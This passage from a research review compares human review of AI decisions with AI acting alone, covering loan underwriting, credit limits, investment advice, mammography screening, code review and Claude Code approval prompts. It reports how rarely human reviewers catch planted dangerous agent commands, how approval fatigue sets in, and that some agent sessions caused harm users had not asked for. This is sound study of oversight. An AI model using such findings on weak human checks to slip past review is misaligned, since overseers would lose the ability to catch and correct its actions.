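Approval can also come at different points. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 experiment with an agent built on GPT-3.5, users edited the agent's plan before it ran and took part again as it carried out each step. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) first tested agents alone on websites designed to manipulate users and found them vulnerable. It then had people do eight tasks by themselves and oversee an agent on eight more. People signalled approval by letting a playback of the agent's actions continue and disagreement by skipping. By Baum and Laux's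 test this is a switch rather than a gate, so the experiment measures the effect of watching an agent, which may differ from the effect of having to approve each action.

### Activity without detection

Putting more effort into checking helps only if it produces evidence that could reveal the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. The basic display listed the agent's steps with summaries between them, and participants using it missed small errors with large effects. Displays that focused attention on the steps gave people useful context, but could also give them reasons to trust an answer they should have questioned.

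*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem when 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

A firm that reviews changes to live systems therefore cannot use the length of a review or the reviewer's confidence to measure the share of defects caught. An engineer may run every existing test on a change to a payment service and still miss a fault that no test covers, yet the review would look thorough in the log. Researchers can count what people missed in an experiment because they know where the defects are, but a firm often learns of a missed defect only when the service fails.

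## Field experiments in lending, investment advice and medical screening

A participant in an online experiment loses at most a small bonus by missing an error. In a field experiment, a firm or clinic randomly assigns its own cases, staff or customers to different arrangements, so errors usually do more harm. Few field experiments can measure the advantage of autonomy, $D$, because they usually compare the AI with people alone, a hybrid with people alone, or two hybrids that give people different amounts of discretion. The AI in these studies is also older than the systems on sale in 2026, which matters most where people improved on the AI's decisions.

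### Machine and human underwriters

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced a system that decided loan applications by itself. The lender kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to the system or an underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares the results. About 2 million applications came from 4,000 car dealers, and 140,000 became loans.

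The human underwriters used a guideline that sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set one interest rate for each tier. The machine, as Jansen and colleagues call it, was a regression equation with inputs such as credit score and income, far simpler than most of what people now call AI.

The loans that people underwrote earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement. The machine charged 0.44 points more interest, on an average rate of about 19%, yet its borrowers defaulted 6.8% less often. About four in ten of the loans were still running when the study ended, so Jansen and colleagues forecast their profit. But the machine's loans also earned 2.5 points more among the 18,887 loans whose full term had passed, so the forecasts don't explain the result.

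These figures are profits per dollar lent. Lenders competed for the loans in auctions, and the human underwriters may have won more loans by offering lower rates, so the figures don't show which side earned more in total.

Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's lead over people grew with the complexity of the loan, although many people would expect human judgment to be most valuable on complicated applications. They measured complexity by how far off a forecast of default was likely to be, given the facts on file. The lead was also larger for borrowers with low credit scores or heavy debts.

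| Borrowers | Machine's lead in profit, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of credit scores | 4.1 |
| Highest quarter of credit scores | 1.9 |
| Lowest quarter of debt relative to income | 1.3 |
| Highest quarter of debt relative to income | 3.6 |

The 2025 version of the study by Jansen and colleagues reports that people and the machine performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. The lender therefore gained least from automating these loans, which a cautious firm would automate first.

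One likely reason people did worse on the hard loans is the guideline. A borrower who only just qualifies for the best tier on credit score, income and loan size gets the best rate under the guideline, whereas the equation adds up the three weaknesses. Some of the machine's lead may therefore reflect a crude pricing rule rather than poor human judgment.

The other reason is that the underwriters' aims differed from the lender's. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value and required a higher interest rate on them. Underwriters who wanted to win auctions could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate just below that limit, and those who lent there took on riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' loans and a profit 7.5 points higher. The lender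 meant the limit as a form of oversight, but it gave underwriters with discretion a reason to lend just below it. In Athey and colleagues' terms, the underwriters were working hard to find the option they themselves preferred.

The experiment shows that the machine's autonomous decisions outperformed the underwriters' decisions, but not how a hybrid would have performed, because no underwriter saw the machine's proposals. If underwriters had changed the machine's decisions only when they had relevant information it lacked, the hybrid would have outperformed both. If they had used the final say to cut rates and win auctions, the hybrid would have lost part of the machine's advantage. In the meta-analysis of laboratory studies, hybrids usually did worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed people, which makes the second outcome more likely but doesn't establish it.

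The result weakens the argument that people should validate complex cases because they are better at them. A firm that wants people to check these cases needs another reason, such as their access to information that isn't in the file.

### More discretion over credit limits

Trade creditors are suppliers that lend to customers by letting them pay after delivery, and they have to decide how much each customer may owe. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 trade creditors that had close to 500,000 customers between them. All subscribed to Credit2B, a company that collects payment records from its members. Since 2017, Credit2B had used a neural network to score each customer's chance of paying on time, and it recommended a credit limit based on the score.

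On 30 November 2018, a random half of the suppliers received an on-screen slider, initially set to the recommended limit. Staff could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other suppliers still saw only the recommendation.

Some employers had previously required staff to follow the recommendation, while others allowed small changes or required a senior manager's approval for larger ones. Moving the slider changed the credit report itself, which most suppliers needed for their approval files, so staff could depart from the recommendation and still have the right paperwork. The slider therefore gave staff more authority. It probably did not change how much time they had, since the seven suppliers that answered a later enquiry reported no changes in staffing or incentives.

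People made decisions in both groups of this experiment, one with more freedom than the other, so it did not compare human decisions with full autonomy. Even before the experiment, the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%, although about a quarter of loans hardly differed at all. After the slider was introduced, this deviation grew by 18% more among suppliers that had it than among those that didn't. Costello and colleagues assume that customers borrow up to their limit because the credit is free. If some customers simply needed to buy less, part of the 62% reflects low demand instead of disagreement with the recommendation.

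The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts to credit and a few large increases. They did not lend more overall, but they moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's, and they sent fewer debts to collection agencies. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by two to three points more on a scale of 100.

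The improvement came mainly from private companies that had no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference to payment or credit quality for publicly listed companies, or for private ones that used Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn.

If the machine alone was equally valuable for both groups, the slider moved $D$ in the hybrid's favour. But the experiment can't show whether $D$ was negative. The extra discretion may have improved a hybrid that was already good, or one that remained worse than following every recommendation.

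The results for different customers bear on a stronger form of the moderation claim, that extra oversight matters more when uncertainty is high. Extra authority helped when the machine had little information about the customer and had no measurable effect elsewhere. This is some of the best field evidence for the claim, but the uncertainty was about the customer, not the machine's error rate. Costello and colleagues did not register the subgroups in advance. They chose them from existing theories of lending and later checked them with a method that searches the data for the groups with the largest effects.

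This seems to conflict with the car loans, where the hardest cases favoured the machine, but the difference may lie in what people could learn. A car loan counted as complex if its outcome was hard to predict from the facts on file, and a person with only those facts can beat an equation only by combining them better. A supplier deals with its customers all the time and learns things that are not on file, such as when one customer said, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". Such soft information also seems to matter at a Chinese small-business lender. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers there add more profit when they collect and use more of it.

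The suppliers' advantage may not last. It disappeared for private companies with social media accounts, which Costello and colleagues take as a sign that the 2017 model could already use unconventional public data. A newer system that could read a supplier's emails and call notes might reduce the advantage further, although the experiment did not include one.

The size of the benefit is also open to doubt. Payments one to thirty days late counted as defaults, so the main result is about punctuality more than losses. Two months is a short time. The data do not record how staff moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues had to infer its use from the amounts customers owed.

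### When a worse credit decision is a better business decision

The slider had the opposite effect on customers that many suppliers competed for. With more discretion, suppliers gave these customers more generous credit, and the customers' payment records and credit scores got worse compared with the control group.

These were false overrides by the model's standard, which was only whether customers would pay on time. But the suppliers also wanted to sell goods, and total orders rose by 68% more in the group with the slider. A sales manager at the mill might accept a late payment from the bakery to keep it from buying flour elsewhere.

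The 68% figure calls for caution because it is a huge effect for a control on a screen, and the order data came partly from customers' own projections. The data don't show whether the extra orders came from the customers that received easier credit. Still, the result shows why researchers have to choose a measure of success before they can count errors. If the mill profits from winning the bakery's business, a study that measures only repayment will undervalue human discretion. In the car-loan study, by contrast, the measure was the lender's profit on each loan, and the people who chased volume did worse.

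### Seeing the algorithm's reasons

Giving people more authority helps only if they use it on the right cases. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) studies how loan evaluators choose which algorithmic recommendations to reject. The article's journal number dates from 2022, so the algorithm is probably at least that old.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Lu, introduces the study as finding that loan officers did better when encouraged to question the AI. Lu describes a narrower comparison between evaluators who could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation and evaluators who could not. Both groups could overrule the algorithm, so the experiment compared two forms of human–AI decision-making.

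Showing the reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, without substantially increasing how often they did, because they could spot recommendations that did not fit the stated reasons. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing the bakery while listing its steady repayments as the most important factor. Lu calls this "self-contradiction". Too much disagreement made decisions worse, but when evaluators overruled the algorithm mainly in cases of self-contradiction, the hybrid did better than either the people or the algorithm alone, which would make it a case of synergy.

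The correction rate would not have shown this improvement, because the two groups made almost the same number of overrides but their decisions differed in quality. Explanations seem to have raised the catch rate relative to the false-override rate, as the break-even condition requires when the algorithm is already accurate.

Most of the gain came from approving good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, and Lu says that risky approvals did not rise significantly. But even a small rise could be expensive for a lender. If a bad loan loses €90,000 and a good one earns €6,000, as in the earlier figures, one extra bad approval cancels the profit from fifteen extra good ones. The balance would be better for the lender on small loans at high interest, and the good borrowers who get loans benefit either way.

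In a related field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025, *1 + 1 > 2?*) also found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about applicants to compare them with. The evaluators noticed previously overlooked connections in the data, and their decisions showed less gender bias. These results fit Sterz and colleagues' argument that a reviewer needs knowledge as well as power.

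### Advice that customers follow

Unlike a loan approval, which takes effect when the bank grants it, investment advice has no effect until a customer acts on it, so a person could make the advice more valuable without making it more accurate.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied this possibility at a large German savings bank in 2021. They trained a neural network on about a million personal loans from an online lending platform, none later than 2018, to predict which borrowers would default. It predicted correctly for 73% of the loans not used in training. The bank was considering letting its customers invest in such loans.

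The study first compared AI advice with hybrid advice. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each judged ten loans, drawn from a set of 24. They gave a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and were then free to keep or change their recommendation. They could earn €10 for each of two randomly selected recommendations that proved correct. Their final recommendations agreed with the AI's in 70% of cases, so they did not simply follow the AI.

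The bankers' final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, but the reported figures imply a 95% interval from roughly eight points worse to two points better, so a substantial loss remains possible. There is little sign that the bankers improved the advice, which is unsurprising because they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and never spoke to the borrowers.

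In the second stage, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two of the bank's branches, and Yang and colleagues analysed the decisions of 130. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep. They decided once on their own and again after seeing advice, and some, chosen by lottery, were paid the result of one decision. A random third received the AI's advice. Another third received the bankers' most common final recommendation for each loan and were told it came from a banker who had worked with AI. The rest received the same recommendations but were told only that they came from a banker.

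Seven of the ten recommendations were right in every group. But customers followed the advice of a banker working with AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone, after adjustment for differences in the customers and the advice. The result does not depend on those adjustments. On the four loans where the two sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% when the AI advised alone.

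The effect was 21.3 points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier and 9.4 points for safer loans, though the smaller effect could have been chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ, but an online experiment in 2024 found the same pattern. If the difference is real, the value of a human–AI hybrid depends on risk for reasons unrelated to catching errors.

### Why people follow it, and when that is dangerous

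The best explanation Yang and colleagues found for why customers followed advice more often when a banker was involved was emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, especially when they were unsure of their own decisions. Expectations of better advice did not seem to explain the difference. In the online experiment, participants on average expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues then told everyone that their adviser was right about 70% of the time and gave everyone identical advice, but participants still followed it 7.1 points more often if they believed a banker had taken part. Customers were probably not attracted by the idea of two advisers checking each other either, because those who believed a banker had worked without AI followed the recommendations about as often as those who knew AI was involved.

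A simple calculation shows when this helps. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right and $\phi$ the share that customers follow. Suppose that following right advice gains a customer $G$, following wrong advice loses them $B$, and ignoring advice changes nothing. If customers can't tell good advice from bad, the average value of a recommendation is

$$\phi\,[\,pG - (1-p)B\,].$$

A banker's involvement raises $\phi$, which increases the customer's gain if the bracket is positive and the loss if it is negative. The next table uses the two follow rates from the loans with identical advice, and invented values of €30 for $G$ and €50 for $B$.

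| Source of advice | Advice that is right | Advice that customers follow | Average value to customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 68.3% | €5.74 |
| Banker with AI, equally accurate | 73% | 79.2% | €6.65 |
| Banker with AI, slightly less accurate | 70% | 79.2% | €4.75 |
| Poor AI alone | 50% | 68.3% | −€6.83 |
| Banker with poor AI | 50% | 79.2% | −€7.92 |

With these figures, a three-point loss of accuracy more than cancels the benefit of greater acceptance. Yang and colleagues measured a difference of that size but could not distinguish it from chance, so whether the banker is worth having depends heavily on their finding on quality. When the advice is wrong half the time, adding a banker's name to it makes customers worse off.

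Customers' final payoff in the experiment was about 45% higher with a banker involved. This was measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives extra weight to avoiding very low payoffs, so it does not mean that the average customer ended up with 45% more money. Yang and colleagues warn against expecting the same benefit where the AI is unreliable, because customers who should discount its advice may trust it when a banker backs it.

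This danger is greatest in the situation a cautious bank worries about, where conditions have changed and the AI's error rate has risen without anyone noticing. The banker may then approve the AI's usual recommendations, and customers may follow them more readily than if they had come from the AI alone. Customers' distrust of machines is a rough safeguard, which the banker's presence weakens.

The bank's interest can also differ from the customer's. A bank that earns a fee whenever someone invests gains from a higher $\phi$ even if the advice is poor. It could get that benefit from bankers who sign everything, which Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing. A study that measures the value of a hybrid by sales or acceptance would count such a signature as a success. No customer has to agree to a change to live software, so a reviewer adds value there only by improving the decision.

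### Deciding how many people look

In all the lending studies, one person or team handled each case. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, instead used AI to decide how many people should examine each mammogram. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in the Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

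Two radiologists normally read every scan in this screening programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each scan in the second group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI never cleared a woman by itself, so the trial compared a hybrid with people alone and cannot give a value for $D$.

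The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They are the closest equivalent in screening to an undetected error. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026).

News coverage described this as a 12% reduction, but the trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily arise by chance. It is safer to conclude that screening with AI did about as well on missed cancers while using much less of the radiologists' time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction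 in reading workload. If workload means the number of readings, scans had about 1.1 readings on average instead of two, so only about one in eight had a second reader.

Radiologists with AI also found 29% more cancers at screening. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

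Together, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have spared some women more dangerous disease later, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm. Both kinds count as successes when sensitivity is calculated.

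The trial shows that a large cut in human oversight need not increase missed errors if the remaining effort goes to the right cases. Ranking the two groups by hours of human review would have put the less effective group first. But radiologists in the trial both had fewer scans to read and worked with AI support, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. It also cannot show whether the scans with the lowest scores still needed to be read by one radiologist.

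The AI was version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial product (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The researchers followed the women for two years, so this version must have been in use by early 2024. A trial with follow-up long enough to show which errors matter will always report on an older system, as will a study of loans that take years to default.

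A bank could copy the design by having one officer read every application and a second read those that the AI flags, but the AI should not simply flag the applications with the highest risk of default. Breast cancer is so rare that even most women with the top score are healthy, so radiologists still have to judge these cases carefully. An application with the highest default score may be an obvious refusal, and a second officer would add little. The second officer would be more useful for a case like the bakery, which has good accounts and one unexplained bad spring.

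## Company records of AI decisions reviewed by staff

Company records often cover years of ordinary work in which staff review AI decisions. But managers choose how to set up the review for their own reasons and usually change other things at the same time, so researchers can rarely tell from the records what the review itself achieved.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Loan officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, decided every application from 2016 to 2020. An AI then decided alone until mid-2023, when the lender hired experienced officers from other institutions and gave them the final say over the AI's recommendations. Chen and colleagues analysed the loans that these officers approved in 2024.

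The lender reportedly returned to using people for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer accept very risky borrowers and charge them enough to cover the likely losses. Stiffer competition also pushed the lender towards a wider range of clients, for whom soft information probably matters more. These reasons fit the claim that human validation suits uncertain cases, but they are evidence of what the managers expected, not of what happened.

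The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit records and data on personal spending. It recommends approval or refusal and proposes a credit limit, interest rate and loan term, even when it recommends refusal. The lender randomly assigns each application to an officer. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who helped prepare the application, then decides and writes down the reasons.

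### Real profit and hypothetical profit

Nobody knows what the lender would have earned by following the AI, so Chen and colleagues estimate it. They first calculate the actual profit on each loan, which is the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent. They then work out the profit on the AI's terms and define the officer's contribution as

$$100 \times \frac{\text{actual profit} - \text{hypothetical profit}}{\text{amount borrowed}}.$$

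In a worked example by Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer allowed 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender earned 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the AI and repaid it on the same schedule. The lender's profit would then have been 3,491 yuan, so the officer's decision added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

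Across 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers, the average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms, an improvement of 1,044 yuan (about $145), or 8.6%. The officers' average contribution was only 0.21% of the amount borrowed, and they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. Taken at face value, these figures make the advantage of autonomy, $D$, slightly negative.

The officers earned more mainly by lending more.

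| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

Dividing average profit by average credit limit gives 8.1% for the officers and 9.5% for the AI. Jansen and colleagues compared car loans by profit per dollar lent, and on this rough version of their measure the AI would also do better here. Total profit is the better measure if the lender has enough money for all its good applicants; otherwise, profit per yuan lent is better. Neither measure accounts for the officers' pay. The officers' extra profit of 1,044 yuan per approved loan has to cover the cost of that half-hour meeting and of meetings with applicants they refused.

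### What made officers more or less useful

Chen and colleagues trained a language model to sort the officers' written comments by topic, so they could see which kinds of soft information officers had used. They also looked for signs of conflicting interests, distrust of the AI and tiredness. The next table shows how much the officers' contribution differed between loans with and without each feature, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. The half-year figures come from Chen and colleagues' presentation of the study.

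| Feature of the loan | All 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long comments by the officer | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comments on business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comments on family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower from same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
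| Application prepared in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has used | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval in the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approval around a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The officers' contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.16 points. Soft information raised it by 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation, while conflicting interests lowered it by 9.7% to 16.2% and signs of distrust and fatigue lowered it by 3.8% to 23.8%. Although these effects are small compared with the variation between loans, they are large relative to the average contribution of 0.21 points, so any of several problems could eliminate the officers' average advantage.

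Facts like the bakery's roadworks helped. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now complete. Another recorded that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business.

Falling behind on targets led officers to make less profitable decisions. A large screen in the meeting room showed each officer's approvals in real time. Officers also had to visit the employees who prepared applications, to stop them misrepresenting borrowers. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers made fewer of these visits to remote areas.

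The largest effect concerns borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it would do better. They reason that the AI has an advantage in these cases, so officers should have deferred to it. But the measure describes the borrower, not the officer's attitude to the AI. A simpler explanation is that officers handled complicated debts badly, much as the underwriters did in Jansen and colleagues' experiment. Requests for documents the AI had already processed may reflect the double counting in Amin and colleagues' model rather than distrust.

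About 38% of the loans went to borrowers who had other loans. If the 1.47-point difference applies evenly, officers lost the lender about 0.7% of the amount borrowed on these loans and made it about 0.8% on the rest. The lender might therefore do better by letting the AI set the terms for borrowers with other loans and keeping officers for everyone else, which is the opposite of a rule that sends the most complicated cases to people.

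### Rewarding quality as well as quantity

On 1 July 2024, the lender began to evaluate officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. Its earlier evaluations had no explicit measure of loan quality.

In the second half of the year, comments on family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and ties to a borrower's home province did much less harm. This roughly matches what the models of effort predict when an officer starts to share the lender's losses. But falling behind colleagues, busy hours, and requests for documents the AI had used all did more harm than before. Officers who worried about defaults may have trusted their own judgment more, including when it was poor. Careful review may also have tired them more.

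The lender applied the policy to everyone at once and, at about the same time, separated its loan department from the department that recruits borrowers. The changes could therefore have another cause. Chen and colleagues also compare what influenced the officers' contribution in each half-year, so the comparison does not show whether the policy raised their contribution overall.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

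A bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. This is an example of the *selective-labels problem*, in which outcomes exist only for cases that were allowed to proceed. The missing cases are not a random sample, because the people or systems under study selected them.

Privacy law forbids the Zhejiang lender to keep information on refused applications. The data therefore contain no cases in which an officer refused a loan that the AI had recommended, and these are the cases in which human validation would prevent a bad loan. The lender told the researchers that officers rarely refuse such loans. If so, people and AI agreed on nearly all the missing cases, and Chen and colleagues argue that omitting them does not affect their conclusions.

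In his discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, Miao Liu of Boston College accepts the argument for the average contribution but not for the effects of soft information. Officers write about family support when it gives them a reason to approve. They may have refused applicants whose relatives would not help, and those applicants would then be missing from the data, so soft information could look more valuable than it is. Liu asks for a count of the loans that the AI recommended and officers refused. He would worry little if these made up less than 5% of applications, but would want stronger caveats at 20% or 30%.

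The officers at this lender mainly gave applicants a second chance. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans in the study. The results are therefore mostly about wrong refusals, whereas the usual argument for human validation in high-risk decisions is about wrong approvals.

The hypothetical profit is least convincing for these loans. Chen and colleagues assume that the lender would have refused the borrower and lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. But their calculation gives the replacement loan the repayment record of the borrower whom the AI recommended refusing. If that borrower paid late, the calculation treats the replacement loan as late too, so it understates the cost of a bad approval.

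Liu raises the same objection to the loans that both sides approved. An officer who doubles a loan may cause the borrower to default, but the calculation assumes a default on the AI's smaller loan as well, which removes the difference between good and bad uses of discretion. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without loans on which a payment was more than ten days late and found similar but somewhat weaker effects. However, this excludes the loans on which the officers' generosity may have caused the late payments. In another check, they assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under either limit, unless the AI's limit was lower. Most of the effects of soft information and fatigue then became too small to distinguish from chance, but the effects of conflicting interests remained.

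The error may be modest at this lender because it nearly always recovers the principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the lender may contact a borrower's relatives and business partners before it sues. A bank that loses €90,000 on a bad loan could not assume the error is modest.

Comparing the lender's profits before and after mid-2023 would not isolate the effect of the hybrid arrangement, because the rate cap, the search for new clients and the new officers all came at about the same time. The lender's switch to that arrangement therefore does not show that its AI had made worse decisions than people would have made about the same clients.

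### More code than people can review

Officers in Zhejiang had half an hour for each applicant, but software reviewers often have much less time for each code change because AI has multiplied the number of changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month. AI wrote about 90% of them by then, according to the company's labels.

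The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, although they reviewed a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were later 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99 unreviewed, about nine times as many as before. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment.

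The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a more lenient review lets more through. Reverts are better evidence, and they suggest that a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. But they don't show that human review had been useless, because AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for. Reverts also count only faults that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. A pricing error that nobody notices for six months isn't counted during that time, and a change that takes down a payment service counts as only one revert in a record of 196,212 pull requests. He et al. acknowledge that their measures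 miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

The selective-labels problem also applies here. A change that a reviewer blocked never ran, so the company can't know whether it would have failed. To estimate the value of review, the company would need to know how similar changes fared with and without review, and what each failure cost.

Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The decline in human review seems to have come more from the total workload than from special trust in AI.

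Records from other organisations point to less review where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI. Among heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators" in the paper), the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%.

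Firms can review less without being careless if they skip review where errors do little harm. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found signs of this in projects that sometimes merge changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. The evidence on how closely people review changes is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers in its open-source sample closed most pull requests co-written by humans and AI without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, yet developers merged them faster.

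### How often people stop an AI agent

Code review happens after an agent has finished, while approval prompts let a person stop the agent before each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before running a command or editing a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Like other correction rates, these figures don't show how carefully people looked, because most commands are harmless and people also reject safe plans that aren't what they want.

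Records of staff reviews are more informative when they include planted errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier that blocks actions it rates as dangerous stopped 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through so many prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

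Anthropic's figures also show how little the testers added to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In this study, full autonomy with a classifier, a form of system-level supervision, was far safer than human approval alone and nearly as safe as the two combined.

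People blocked a much larger share of overreaching actions in Yan's experiment, where such actions were far more common. The lower rate here fits the prediction that people look less carefully for errors that are rare, though the tasks and the definitions of an error also differed. Anthropic's testers had less to lose than most developers because they were not working on their own code. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption.

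Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own settings, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of work they did in each mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, though it did not test whether they would catch more errors there.

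By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the approval prompts or told it not to ask again before running shell commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. According to Blockchain News, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%.

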